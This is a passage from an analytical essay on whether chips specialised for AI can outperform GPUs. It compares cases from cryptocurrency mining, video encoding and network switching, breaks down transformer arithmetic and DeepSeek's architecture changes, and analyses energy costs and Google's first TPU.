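On H.264, then, the VCU beat the GPU by less than five times per dollar. The T4 did as well as it did because Nvidia had already put a small fixed-function video encoder on it. The buyer of a T4 pays for many other circuits that video doesn't use, and removing those is where much of the VCU's advantage came from. This is a better guide to AI than the comparison with CPUs, since today's GPUs contain fixed-function matrix units in the same way. (The VCU also had the benefit of software written around it, and the chips came from different process nodes.)

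Memory bandwidth was the VCU's tightest constraint too, but video encoding reads memory in a predictable order. The chip can fetch blocks of pixels before it needs them, keep the area it is searching in on-chip memory, and compress stored frames to halve the memory traffic. Ethash's designers made sure that none of these techniques would work for mining.

Google's VCUs handled half of the main upload workload at launch and all of it by the seventh month. Encoding five seconds of 4K video in VP9 could take 15 minutes in software, so Google had used VP9 only for its most popular videos. With VCUs, it could encode every upload in both H.264 and VP9.

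Network switches are a second stable case, and one that people in AI have brought up themselves. Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Or ASIC For LLM Scale-Up?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in March 2025 that a chip for one given model could be very efficient if its maker gave up some of a GPU's flexibility. The column then recalls that networks once ran on x86 processors, the kind in ordinary PCs, and now run on switch chips, because the kinds of packets change only slowly. (It isn't clear whether Altman or the columnist drew the comparison.)

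A network switch reads the address at the front of each packet, looks it up in a table and sends the packet out through the right port. In the early 2010s, switch designers estimated that their chips were about a hundred times as fast as CPUs. Packet formats last for decades because every device on a network has to agree on them. AI companies can replace their models without coordinating with one another, so switch chips are a poor precedent for a chip that runs only one model.

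### A task that is stable only in part

Anton is a series of supercomputers that D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, has built since 2008 to simulate how proteins and other molecules move. A simulation advances in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second. At every step, the computer works out the forces between nearby atoms and moves each atom slightly. A useful run can need billions of steps, and because each step depends on the last, adding more ordinary computers soon stops making the simulation faster.

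Most of the arithmetic in a simulation goes into forces between pairs of atoms, so Anton's designers built fixed pipelines for those. Chemists keep revising the rest of the calculation, so the designers left it to programmable cores on the same chip. Even the pipelines use tables that users can change to set how the force varies with distance. The laboratory reported in 2014 that its second machine simulated a standard system of 23,558 atoms 180 times as fast as any general-purpose computer.

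Anton made single simulations faster, but we can infer little from that about cost per simulation, which is what most users care about. Most molecular simulation still runs on GPUs. Anton met the technical conditions well enough, but its market was too small for the rest of the field to follow.

### Specialised machines that lost

Lisp machines were 1980s workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used at the time. Their processors checked data types while doing arithmetic and helped reclaim unused memory, two tasks that slowed Lisp down on ordinary computers. By the late 1980s, cheaper workstations with standard microprocessors and better compilers ran Lisp about as well. The best-known maker, Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

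Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that general-purpose processors used to improve so fast that they soon overtook any specialised rival. Large sales paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers, and specialised chips with small markets couldn't keep up. They contrast this with the electric motor. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor that could drive several different appliances. Motors improved and fell in price much more slowly than computer chips, so manufacturers ended up fitting each appliance with its own motor.

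Thompson and Spanuth report that processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but less than 10% a year after 2008. A general-purpose chip improving at 48% a year makes up a tenfold disadvantage in about six years, compared with 24 years at 10%. The slowdown gives specialised chips much longer to earn back their cost. However, an AI chip has to stay ahead of GPUs, and slower progress in CPUs doesn't guarantee that it will.

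### The cases compared

These few cases aren't enough to estimate the odds that AI will follow Bitcoin. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened, and nobody keeps a list of the specialised chips that companies considered but never built. The gains in the table also mix energy, cost and speed, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The cases are better evidence about causes. Monero comes closest to an experiment, because its hash function changed overnight while the machines and their owners stayed the same. The effect of memory is also fairly clear, because Bitcoin, Litecoin and Ethereum miners all wanted the cheapest hashes, but the three hash functions needed different amounts of memory.

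| Task | Stability of the function | Dependence on memory | Gain over the best general chip of the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (SHA-256) | Unchanged since 2009 | Almost none | Several hundred times (energy) | ASICs took over |
| Litecoin (Scrypt) | Stable | 128 kilobytes, fits on the chip | About 155 times (modelled cost) | ASICs took over |
| Ethereum (Ethash) | Stable until mining ended in 2022 | Gigabytes, with unpredictable reads | About 2 to 6 times (energy, from estimates and ratings) | GPUs did most of the mining |
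| Monero (CryptoNight) | Changed three times in a year | 2 megabytes, fills much of the chip | About 50 times (advocates' estimate) | Each change shut out existing ASICs |
| Monero (RandomX) | New random programs at every attempt | About 2 gigabytes | Little, on 2023 ratings | CPUs remained competitive |
| Video encoding | Published standards, evolving software | High but predictable | Under 5 times a GPU on H.264, 33 times a CPU on VP9 (cost) | Google moved its uploads to VCUs |
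| Network switching | Packet formats last for decades | Address tables | Around 100 times a CPU (speed, rough) | Switch chips took over |
| Molecular dynamics (Anton) | Stable core, changing details | Moderate; communication between chips matters more | 180 times (speed of one simulation) | A few machines; most users stayed with GPUs |
| Lisp programs | Stable language | Similar to other software | A lead that had gone by the late 1980s | General processors won |

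## Do neural networks share a fixed core of operations?

Neural networks fall between Bitcoin's fixed function and Monero's changing one. Some of their steps have hardly changed in decades, while others change several times a year. Going through one layer of a transformer helps show what Heim's common building blocks might be.

### The arithmetic in one layer

A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token and outputs a list of the same length. Within the layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

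Google's BERT-large, a language model from 2018, makes a good example because its dimensions are modest. Each token is a list of 1,024 numbers, and the text here is 512 tokens long. For each token, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's numbers by three grids of weights, each 1,024 by 1,024, to produce a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query with the keys of all 512 tokens. It does this separately in 16 "heads", each of which works with 64 of the 1,024 numbers, so the result is 16 × 512 scores.
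3. It applies softmax, a function that turns each head's scores into positive fractions that add up to 1.
4. It uses these fractions to take a weighted average of the 512 values.
5. It multiplies the result by a fourth 1,024-by-1,024 grid, adds the token's original numbers back in (a residual connection) and rescales the total (normalisation).
6. In the feed-forward network, it multiplies by a grid that widens the list to 4,096 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and multiplies by another grid that narrows the list back to 1,024. It then adds and rescales again.

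At two operations per weight, each 1,024-by-1,024 grid costs about 2.1 million FLOP.

| Step | FLOP per token | Matrix multiplication? |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 6.29 million | Yes |
| Scores against 512 keys | 1.05 million | Yes |
| Softmax | About 0.05 million | No |
| Weighted average of values | 1.05 million | Yes |
| Fourth grid | 2.10 million | Yes |
| Two feed-forward grids | 16.78 million | Yes |
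| Additions, rescaling and zeroing | About 0.03 million | No |

Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.7% of the total. (The softmax figure assumes six operations per score. Charging more for an exponential would lower the share slightly, but hardly below 99%.)

Running time is a different matter. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, timed a BERT-large layer during training on Nvidia V100 GPUs, using the standard software PyTorch:

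| Kind of operation | Share of arithmetic | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Softmax and normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Additions, zeroing and similar steps | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The small operations take so long because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the GPU spends most of that time moving data. If a chip multiplied matrices infinitely fast and did everything else at the V100's speed, it would train this layer only about 2.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.39).

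Software caused some of the lost time. Ivanov and colleagues made the layer run 1.3 times as fast on the same GPUs by choosing better data layouts and merging neighbouring operations, so that intermediate results didn't have to go out to memory and back. The shares of running time will differ on newer chips and software. But the V100 already had matrix units, and as these get faster, the other operations take up a larger share of the remaining time. A designer of a fixed-function chip therefore has to build the other 0.2% of the arithmetic into silicon as well, or leave it to a programmable part of the chip. Researchers often change the operations in that 0.2%, which makes the designer's job harder.

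### Operations, architectures and weights

Networks could converge on the same operations, the same architecture (the order and arrangement of the operations), or even the same weights. A matrix unit requires only shared operations, an architecture-specific chip requires a shared architecture, and a model-specific chip requires shared weights.

There is very good evidence that neural networks share a core of operations. Jouppi, one of the TPU's designers, says in the 2025 talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that Google started its first TPU project in late 2013. That was more than three years before the transformer existed. The chip's grid of multipliers was still useful because the networks of the time, like transformers, consisted mostly of matrix multiplications. Google's engineers report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) that the block diagram of their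 2017 training chip still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, the seventh generation.

The TPU v4 is an even better test. Google began designing it two years before the paper on GPT-3, which started the enthusiasm for large language models. Google later used these chips to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, and the chips sustained 57.8% of their peak speed for 50 days.

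Matrix multiplication isn't quite the only shared operation, because recommendation models also look up rows in enormous tables, with one row for each word or product. A grid of multipliers doesn't help with these lookups, so Google added a separate unit, the SparseCore. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) report in *TPU v4* that it makes such models five to seven times as fast while using only 5% of the chip's area and power.

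Architectures have been much less stable. Jouppi and colleagues recorded which kinds of network Google ran on its TPUs:

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (training and inference) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward and recommendation networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
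| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | None | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix training with inference, so small differences between them mean little, but the fall of recurrent networks is too large for that mix to explain. These networks read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. They still made up 29% of inference in early 2020, but only 2% of training by October 2022. Jouppi and colleagues comment that special hardware for recurrent networks would have been "of little use" once their popularity collapsed.

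By 2026, transformers had reached 74% of Google's internal training on TPUs. Networks may be converging on this design, but one type can dominate for a while without being permanent. Simple feed-forward and recommendation networks held 61% in 2016 and less than half of that three years later. Google's engineers estimate that designing, making and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, whereas transformers went from publication to 21% of Google's workload in 15 months.

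The types of transformer in use also changed during these years. All the transformer work in the 2020 column was BERT, which reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. By October 2022, large language models had overtaken BERT, with 31% of the workload to BERT's 26%. A chip built only for BERT would have had no support for generating text token by token.

Networks also change in size. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that advances in networks change the workload and that networks grow by a factor of 1.5 each year. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 3.4 during a three-year chip project.

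Weights show no convergence. Google released 43 versions of one production recommendation model between 2017 and 2022, or about one every six weeks, and the number of weights grew by a factor of 4.2. A chip with the first version's weights built into its circuits would have been about 17 versions out of date after two years, whereas ordinary TPUs of five different designs could all run the model. A company might keep using an old language model because it is cheap and good enough, so the rate of new releases doesn't settle whether such a chip can make money, but anyone who buys one commits to a single version.

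### What has changed inside the transformer

The 74% figure counts every variety of transformer together, and a chip for one architecture needs to know much more than that. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes unusually full descriptions of its language models, which makes it possible to check the details. Suppose an engineer had designed a chip in 2024 around DeepSeek-V3, released that December. The chip accepts any weights but performs V3's steps in a fixed order. Could it run the models that DeepSeek released in 2026? (This chip is stricter than Etched's Sohu, which allows some variation in attention.)

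Mixture of experts would have caused the least trouble for a chip built for DeepSeek-V3. In this design, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters (mostly weights) but uses only 49 billion of them for any token. DeepSeek had already used experts in V3 and kept the framework, but it replaced the function that scores the experts, and in the first few layers it now assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token. A programmer could make both changes with little effort, but a chip with the old function in its circuits would send tokens to the wrong experts.

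An older fixed chip, designed for transformers without experts, could have multiplied the matrices. But without a router to select experts, it would have had to run every expert for every token, which takes around 33 times as much arithmetic.

DeepSeek has changed attention much more, because attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. In the BERT-large layer, computing attention's scores and averages for one token takes 4,096 FLOP for every token in the text. This equals the rest of the layer's matrix arithmetic at about 6,100 tokens and is about 160 times as much at a million tokens. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache.

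DeepSeek's remedy is to first compress the stored entries, merging several tokens into one. A small scoring step called the indexer, which takes little compute, then picks the entries most likely to matter, and the model applies full attention only to those. DeepSeek first used this kind of selection in 2025, and V4 combines two versions of the approach. In the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, 21 layers select the top 512 entries and 20 others read everything from a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

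DeepSeek changed the design again the same year. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it dropped the layers with 128-to-1 compression and let some layers reuse an earlier layer's cache. Some of these layers choose their own entries from the shared cache, while others also reuse the earlier layer's choices. DeepSeek also split the 40 layers in half. The upper half builds its main cache from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers' full computation. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

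These changes reduce the main cache to 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model would have needed 437 times as much, nearly 390 gigabytes. With the changes, lengthening the text 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter. The same increase in length would raise it about a hundredfold in the BERT-large layer.

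The 2024 chip couldn't run any of this. It has no indexer and no circuit for picking the 512 highest scores, and it is built for layers that each make their own keys and values. It couldn't skip the selection and attend to everything, because the weights were trained to use compressed entries. Even a chip hard-wired for V4's exact attention would have failed on V4.1. A chip that kept V3's attention would have competed with programmable chips that did a small fraction of the work on long texts.

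V4 changed even the residual connection, a simple addition that had seemed one of the parts of a transformer least likely to change. It replaced the addition with several parallel streams of numbers, which each layer mixes using a small grid computed from the input. DeepSeek found that unconstrained mixing made training unstable, so it forces every row and column of the grid to add up to 1. The model makes all the entries positive, then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, repeating these divisions 20 times. A chip with only an adder in that position can't perform these operations, however many multipliers it has elsewhere. V4.1 changed the mixing again.

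V4.1 also has a lookup memory with 196 billion parameters, which DeepSeek calls Engram. The model reads only a few of these parameters for each token. This resembles the table lookups in recommendation models more than anything in the BERT-large layer.

Other developers have replaced attention in some layers altogether. Linear attention and its relatives, the state-space models, keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. In the simplest version, the summary is a grid *S*, which each new token updates:

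*S* (new) = *S* (old) + key × value

"Key × value" means the grid of all products of one key number and one value number. The layer reads from the summary by multiplying the query by *S*. With 64 numbers per key and per value, *S* has 4,096 entries, as many as an ordinary cache holds after 32 tokens, and it never grows. But the model can't look up an exact earlier token that the summary has blurred, so most developers build hybrids with some ordinary attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses linear attention in three layers out of four.

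Linear attention resembles the recurrent networks that almost disappeared from Google's table, since both carry a summary from one token to the next. Our 2024 chip couldn't run a hybrid because it has no circuit for updating that summary. The direction of change isn't settled either. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of a model in early 2025, then returned to full attention later that year, so a chip designer who had bet on either would have been wrong within months.

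Diffusion language models change how the layers are used to generate text. They start with blanks in place of the answer and fill in or revise many tokens on each pass, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. Google demonstrated one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Some of these models use a nearly standard transformer layer in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, as in BERT. A fixed chip could run such a model if its maker had allowed for attention in both directions and kept the generation loop in software, but not if left-to-right generation were built into the circuits.

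Number formats have also changed, from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Jouppi recalls that Google's software already stored 32-bit numbers as 16 bits by dropping the less significant half. The designers of the second TPU turned this into a hardware format called BF16. The standard 16-bit format of the time couldn't represent numbers above 65,504, while BF16 has the same range as a 32-bit number, with less precision. BF16 needed less multiplier circuitry and let researchers move models between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs with the same results.

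Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, could multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the first TPU to do so was Ironwood, which became generally available in late 2025 and performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. DeepSeek's V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek notes that existing hardware does this no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, though future hardware could be a third more efficient.

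An older chip handles a new number format better than a new kind of attention. An 8-bit multiplier can represent every 4-bit value, so a chip from two years earlier could run a 4-bit model at its old speed, as long as something on the chip unpacked the numbers and applied any scaling factors. But a chip with only 4-bit multipliers would be useless for the parts of V4 that still need more precision. Designers can therefore protect themselves by supporting a wider format than they expect to need, though this takes more chip area and power. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, whose first chip handled only integers, had learned a similar lesson by 2021, when they noted that some inference tasks require floating point.

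All the detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek, which may be an extreme case because it puts unusual effort into cutting costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable descriptions of their best models, and they may change their architectures less often. But a chipmaker hoping to sell to many customers would need several of them to stay with the same design, and it would be a serious loss if even one large customer switched to another.

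### Did hardware cause the convergence?

So far, this comparison has assumed that researchers choose networks and chip designers follow. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware also influences what researchers choose. She writes that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better.

Her main historical example is deep learning itself. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but CPUs were bad at the parallel arithmetic these required, and the approach made little progress for decades. GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, happened to be good at that arithmetic. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The comparison strongly suggests that hardware influenced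 which ideas researchers took seriously.

Google's account of the transformer's rise also fits the argument. Jouppi and colleagues point out that recurrent networks read their input in sequence, while transformers process it all at once, so the operations can run in parallel and developers can train on much more data. This advantage exists only on a chip with thousands of multipliers, so recurrent networks would have been much more competitive on a machine that performed one operation at a time.

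Hooker's example for modern accelerators comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019). Barham and Isard examined capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks. Capsule networks include some unusual steps that run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Barham and Isard blame software as well as chips. Compilers for accelerators rely on large, finely tuned routines for standard operations, which are fast but inflexible. Engineers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks, while a researcher who tries a new operation finds that it runs slowly and gives up.

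Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware that suited them better, which weakens this evidence. They may not have been very good. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to establish, and this limits what anyone can conclude from a list of neglected ideas.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and suggests that hardware built for transformers could hold back text diffusion. This seems a poor example because many text diffusion models consist of transformer layers. They should run well on hardware that multiplies matrices quickly, and only chips that also fixed the order in which a model generates tokens would hold them back.

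*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) accepts that hardware guides research but argues that researchers can also guide hardware. It recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which helps create a market for those chips. V4's 4-bit experts are a fair example, since part of their benefit depends on hardware that nobody had built. DeepSeek's other changes also suggest that the lottery is less strict than Hooker feared. Picking the top 512 entries and sending tokens to different experts are irregular operations that run poorly on a grid of multipliers. DeepSeek made them fast by writing its own low-level routines, though a doctoral student with an equally unusual idea probably couldn't do the same.

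Still, DeepSeek's innovations mostly reduce the number of matrix multiplications or the data they need, and none of them eliminates the operation. In 2020, Hooker called matrix multiplication a "safe target" for chip designers because so many commercial systems depended on it, and she has been right so far. Hardware probably explains a good part of this stability. It explains much less about which variety of transformer a company uses, because programmable chips don't strongly favor any one variety.

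Architecture-specific chips would change that competition. Suppose one type of transformer had chips ten times as efficient as GPUs. A new architecture that needed half the arithmetic would beat the old one if both ran on GPUs, but running it on GPUs would still cost five times as much as running the old one on its special chips. Most developers would have good reason to stay with the old design, much as the owners of Bitcoin miners did to keep SHA-256. But AI companies can switch on their own, and DeepSeek's changes since V3.2 have cut computation by more than half at a context length of a million tokens. The more efficient its special chips were, the better a fixed architecture could survive improvements of that size.

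## How much more efficient than a GPU could a specialised chip be?

The last section described hypothetical specialised chips ten times as efficient as GPUs. Whether anyone could build such a chip depends on where a GPU's energy goes, since a specialised chip can save only the energy that the task doesn't need. Chip designers measure this energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At 1 pJ per operation, a chip drawing one watt can do a trillion operations a second.

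### Where a processor's energy goes

A processor spends energy on arithmetic, on handling instructions and on moving data. The usual reference for these costs is Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, repeats the figures in a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). They describe 45 nm chips, which are several generations old, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values:

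| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM (separate memory chips) | 640 |

Reading a number from DRAM takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. In a second talk, *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Dally estimates that an addition uses as much energy as moving the same bits 10 micrometres across a chip, so moving them one millimetre uses as much as a hundred additions.

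A CPU also uses energy to process instructions. Before it can add two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it, schedule it and collect the operands. Dally puts the total for one ARM core at about 250 pJ per instruction, while a 16-bit addition on the same 28 nm process takes 0.032 pJ. For a task that consists only of such additions, the CPU uses nearly 8,000 times as much energy on the instruction as on the addition.

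Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) studied a complete program, an H.264 video encoder, in *Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips*. Encoding video used 500 times as much energy on a chip with four small general-purpose processors as on an ASIC. They then customised the processors in two steps to see which changes would close the gap.

First, they made improvements that would help many programs. Each instruction now handled up to 18 values at once, the processor could start three instructions together, and the arithmetic circuits were only as wide as the data required. This cut energy use by a factor of seven. Over 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead, because the arithmetic itself used so little.

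Hameed and colleagues next added instructions designed for video encoding. An encoder, for example, has to find where a block of pixels was in the previous frame, so it compares the block with many nearby positions. For this they built a unit that stores the pixels in its own registers, shifts them sideways or down through simple wiring, and computes 256 differences per instruction. Such units cut energy use by a further factor of 25. The processors could still run software, but they now used at most three times as much energy as the ASIC.

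A programmable chip can recover most of the advantage of a fixed-function one if each instruction does hundreds of operations on data that is already nearby. Having the data nearby is as important as doing many operations per instruction. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) points out that memory accesses limit how far the energy per operation can fall, and that very large savings are possible only when the DRAM is mostly idle. A Bitcoin miner meets this condition almost perfectly.

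### How GPUs took most of the advantage

Nvidia followed much the same course as Hameed and colleagues by giving its GPUs instructions that do more and more arithmetic. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and fetching its operands takes about 30 pJ, whatever the instruction does. The last two columns below follow from his energy figures:

| Nvidia instruction | What it computes | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Most that removing it could gain |
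|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21 times |
| HDP4A | Four multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6 times |
| HMMA | A small matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27 times |
| IMMA | A small matrix multiplication, 8-bit integers | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19 times |

The gain is the total energy divided by the arithmetic energy, so for HMMA it is 140 ÷ 110. (Dally's own percentages are 2000, 500, 22 and 16. He seems to have divided by the arithmetic alone in the first two rows and by the total in the others.)

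A chip with no instruction overhead could be about 21 times as efficient at this arithmetic as a GPU without matrix instructions, but at most about 1.27 times as efficient as a GPU with them. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because the specialised chip still has to fetch its operands. It also applies only to the energy that goes into matrix instructions. If they accounted for half of a GPU's power, removing their overhead would reduce the total by about a tenth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubles about every three years, so a gain of 1.27 times equals roughly one year of progress at that rate.

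Dally also breaks down the improvement in Nvidia's chips over a decade. The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 performs about 4,000 trillion. He divides this thousandfold gain as follows:

- Smaller number formats, from 32-bit floating point to 8 bits, contributed a factor of about 16.
- More complex instructions, including the matrix ones, contributed about 12.5.
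- Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm, contributed about 2.5.
- Sparsity contributed about 2. If developers set two of every four weights to zero, the chip can skip those multiplications.

Developers who don't prune their weights in this way get a gain of about 500 times. That gain is per chip, and an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the gain per watt is smaller. Dally's factor for manufacturing also looks low compared with the results of the physical model that Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied to Bitcoin miners. Smaller transistors made room for the extra multipliers, but he seems to count those under formats and instructions.

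Number formats and instructions together gave a 200-fold gain, and they are the first things a designer of a specialised AI chip would have changed. A start-up competing with the K20X could have had those gains to itself, but the H100 already has them, so a start-up competing with it has to find others.

Nvidia's researchers have looked for efficiency gains with a small test chip for transformers. It performs 39.1 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 by Dally's figures. But much of this gap has little to do with specialisation. The researchers measured the test chip at 0.46 volts, close to its slowest setting, and Dally notes that running a circuit at 0.5 volts instead of 0.7 halves its energy use. Half of the chip's inputs were zeros, which take less energy to process. The chip also measures just 0.153 square millimetres and has no external memory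 to power. Dally calls such accelerators testbeds for GPU cores, so if an idea works, Nvidia can put it in its next GPU.

### What the first TPU gained

Google's first TPU is the best-documented case of a specialised AI chip beating a GPU by a wide margin. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project began with a 2013 projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU for inference, and had the chip in service 15 months later.

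The chip has a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers for 8-bit integers (65,536 in all), with 28 megabytes of memory beside it. Its designers left out the caches, branch prediction and other features that help a CPU run unpredictable programs, so the control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. It has about a dozen instructions, and a single one can run for thousands of clock cycles, so the overhead of fetching it is negligible.

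Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google was using in 2015, Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They tested six of Google's own networks, which accounted for 95% of its neural-network inference. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two GPU dies, which was itself less than twice as fast as the CPU. For whole servers, the TPU's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the K80's, or 25 to 29 times excluding the host CPUs' power.

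The K80 was a weak baseline for this work, though. It had no matrix units, and each die had 2,496 multipliers for 32-bit numbers, with no faster mode for 8-bit ones. Google's developers also required fast answers, within 7 milliseconds for one network. To meet that limit, the K80 could process only 16 requests at once, which held it to 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU could process 200 and reach 80% of its own maximum.

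Peak speeds show how fast later GPUs made up the difference:

| Chip | Peak operations per second (trillions) | Rated power (watts) | Trillions per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One K80 die (28 nm) | 2.8, at 32 bits | 150 | 0.02 |
| First TPU (28 nm) | 92, at 8 bits | 75 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia P40, 2016 (16 nm) | 47, at 8 bits | 250 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia H100, 2022 (5 nm) | 2,000, at 8 bits | 700 | 2.9 |

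On this measure, the first TPU was 66 times as efficient as the K80 but less than seven times as efficient as the P40, which added fast 8-bit arithmetic but no matrix units. The H100 has both and is more than twice as efficient as the first TPU. Newer manufacturing helped the later GPUs a great deal, so the table doesn't prove that their design is as good as the TPU's. Current chips are a fairer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives the peak 8-bit speed of Google's Ironwood as 4,614 trillion operations a second and that of Nvidia's Blackwell as about 5,000.

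The CPU comparison has a similar weakness. Jouppi and colleagues ran the neural networks on the CPU in floating point because converting them to 8-bit integers took so much work. The one network they did convert ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

### When memory sets the speed

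The TPU's advantage over the K80 also varied between networks. It was 60 times as fast on one but no faster on another, a recurrent network on which it reached only 3% of its peak speed. On four of the six networks, the TPU spent most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model to estimate how design changes would have affected the TPU's speed. Quadrupling the clock rate would have barely sped up the four networks limited by memory bandwidth. Enlarging the grid of multipliers to 512 by 512 would have slightly reduced average performance, because many layers wouldn't have filled it. But giving the TPU the K80's type of memory, with over five times the bandwidth, would have made it about three times as fast while using an extra 10 watts per chip.

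Language models have the same problem in decode, as the earlier Llama example showed. Suppose that 70-billion-weight model runs at 8 bits per weight on an Ironwood chip, whose memory delivers 7.37 terabytes a second. For each token,

time to read the weights = 70 gigabytes ÷ 7.37 terabytes per second = 9.5 milliseconds

time for the arithmetic = 140 billion operations ÷ 4,614 trillion per second = 0.03 milliseconds

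The chip can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace.

When several users share one read of the weights, each still adds 0.03 milliseconds of arithmetic. Ignoring the stored attention data, the effect of faster multipliers is:

| Sequences processed together | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Gain from multipliers ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.03 | None |
| 100 | 9.5 | 3.0 | None |
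| 313 | 9.5 | 9.5 | None |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 30.3 | 3.2 times |

Improving a chip's arithmetic therefore gains nothing until the chip processes more than about 300 sequences at once. At 1,000 sequences, the gain is at most 3.2 times, because reading the weights then becomes the limit again.

Stored attention data makes this worse. As Peake explains, each request has its own KV cache, and users can't share the reading of it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and at 8 bits each layer stores 2,048 bytes per token, for a total of about 164 kilobytes. Once a text passes roughly 1,400 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than the 0.03 milliseconds of arithmetic for its next token. From then on, adding users can never make arithmetic the bottleneck, no matter how many of them the chip serves. (DeepSeek's compressed caches would raise this threshold a great deal.)

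Memory access also uses most of the energy. Dally puts a DRAM access at about 5 pJ per bit, so reading 70 gigabytes takes 2.8 joules. The 70 billion multiplications and additions take about 0.02 joules, even at Horowitz's energy figures for 45 nm chips. For a single user, a chip whose arithmetic used no energy would save less than 1% of the total.

Faster memory helps much more. Dally modelled a Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) with ten times its normal memory bandwidth, running a language model with 20 billion weights. It produced 3.6 times as many tokens per second with large batches, and 8.9 times as many when each user had to receive a token every 20 milliseconds. These are Nvidia's projections rather than measurements, but they agree with the simple calculation above. This gain doesn't depend on specialisation, since the modelled chip is still a GPU.

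### Prefill and training

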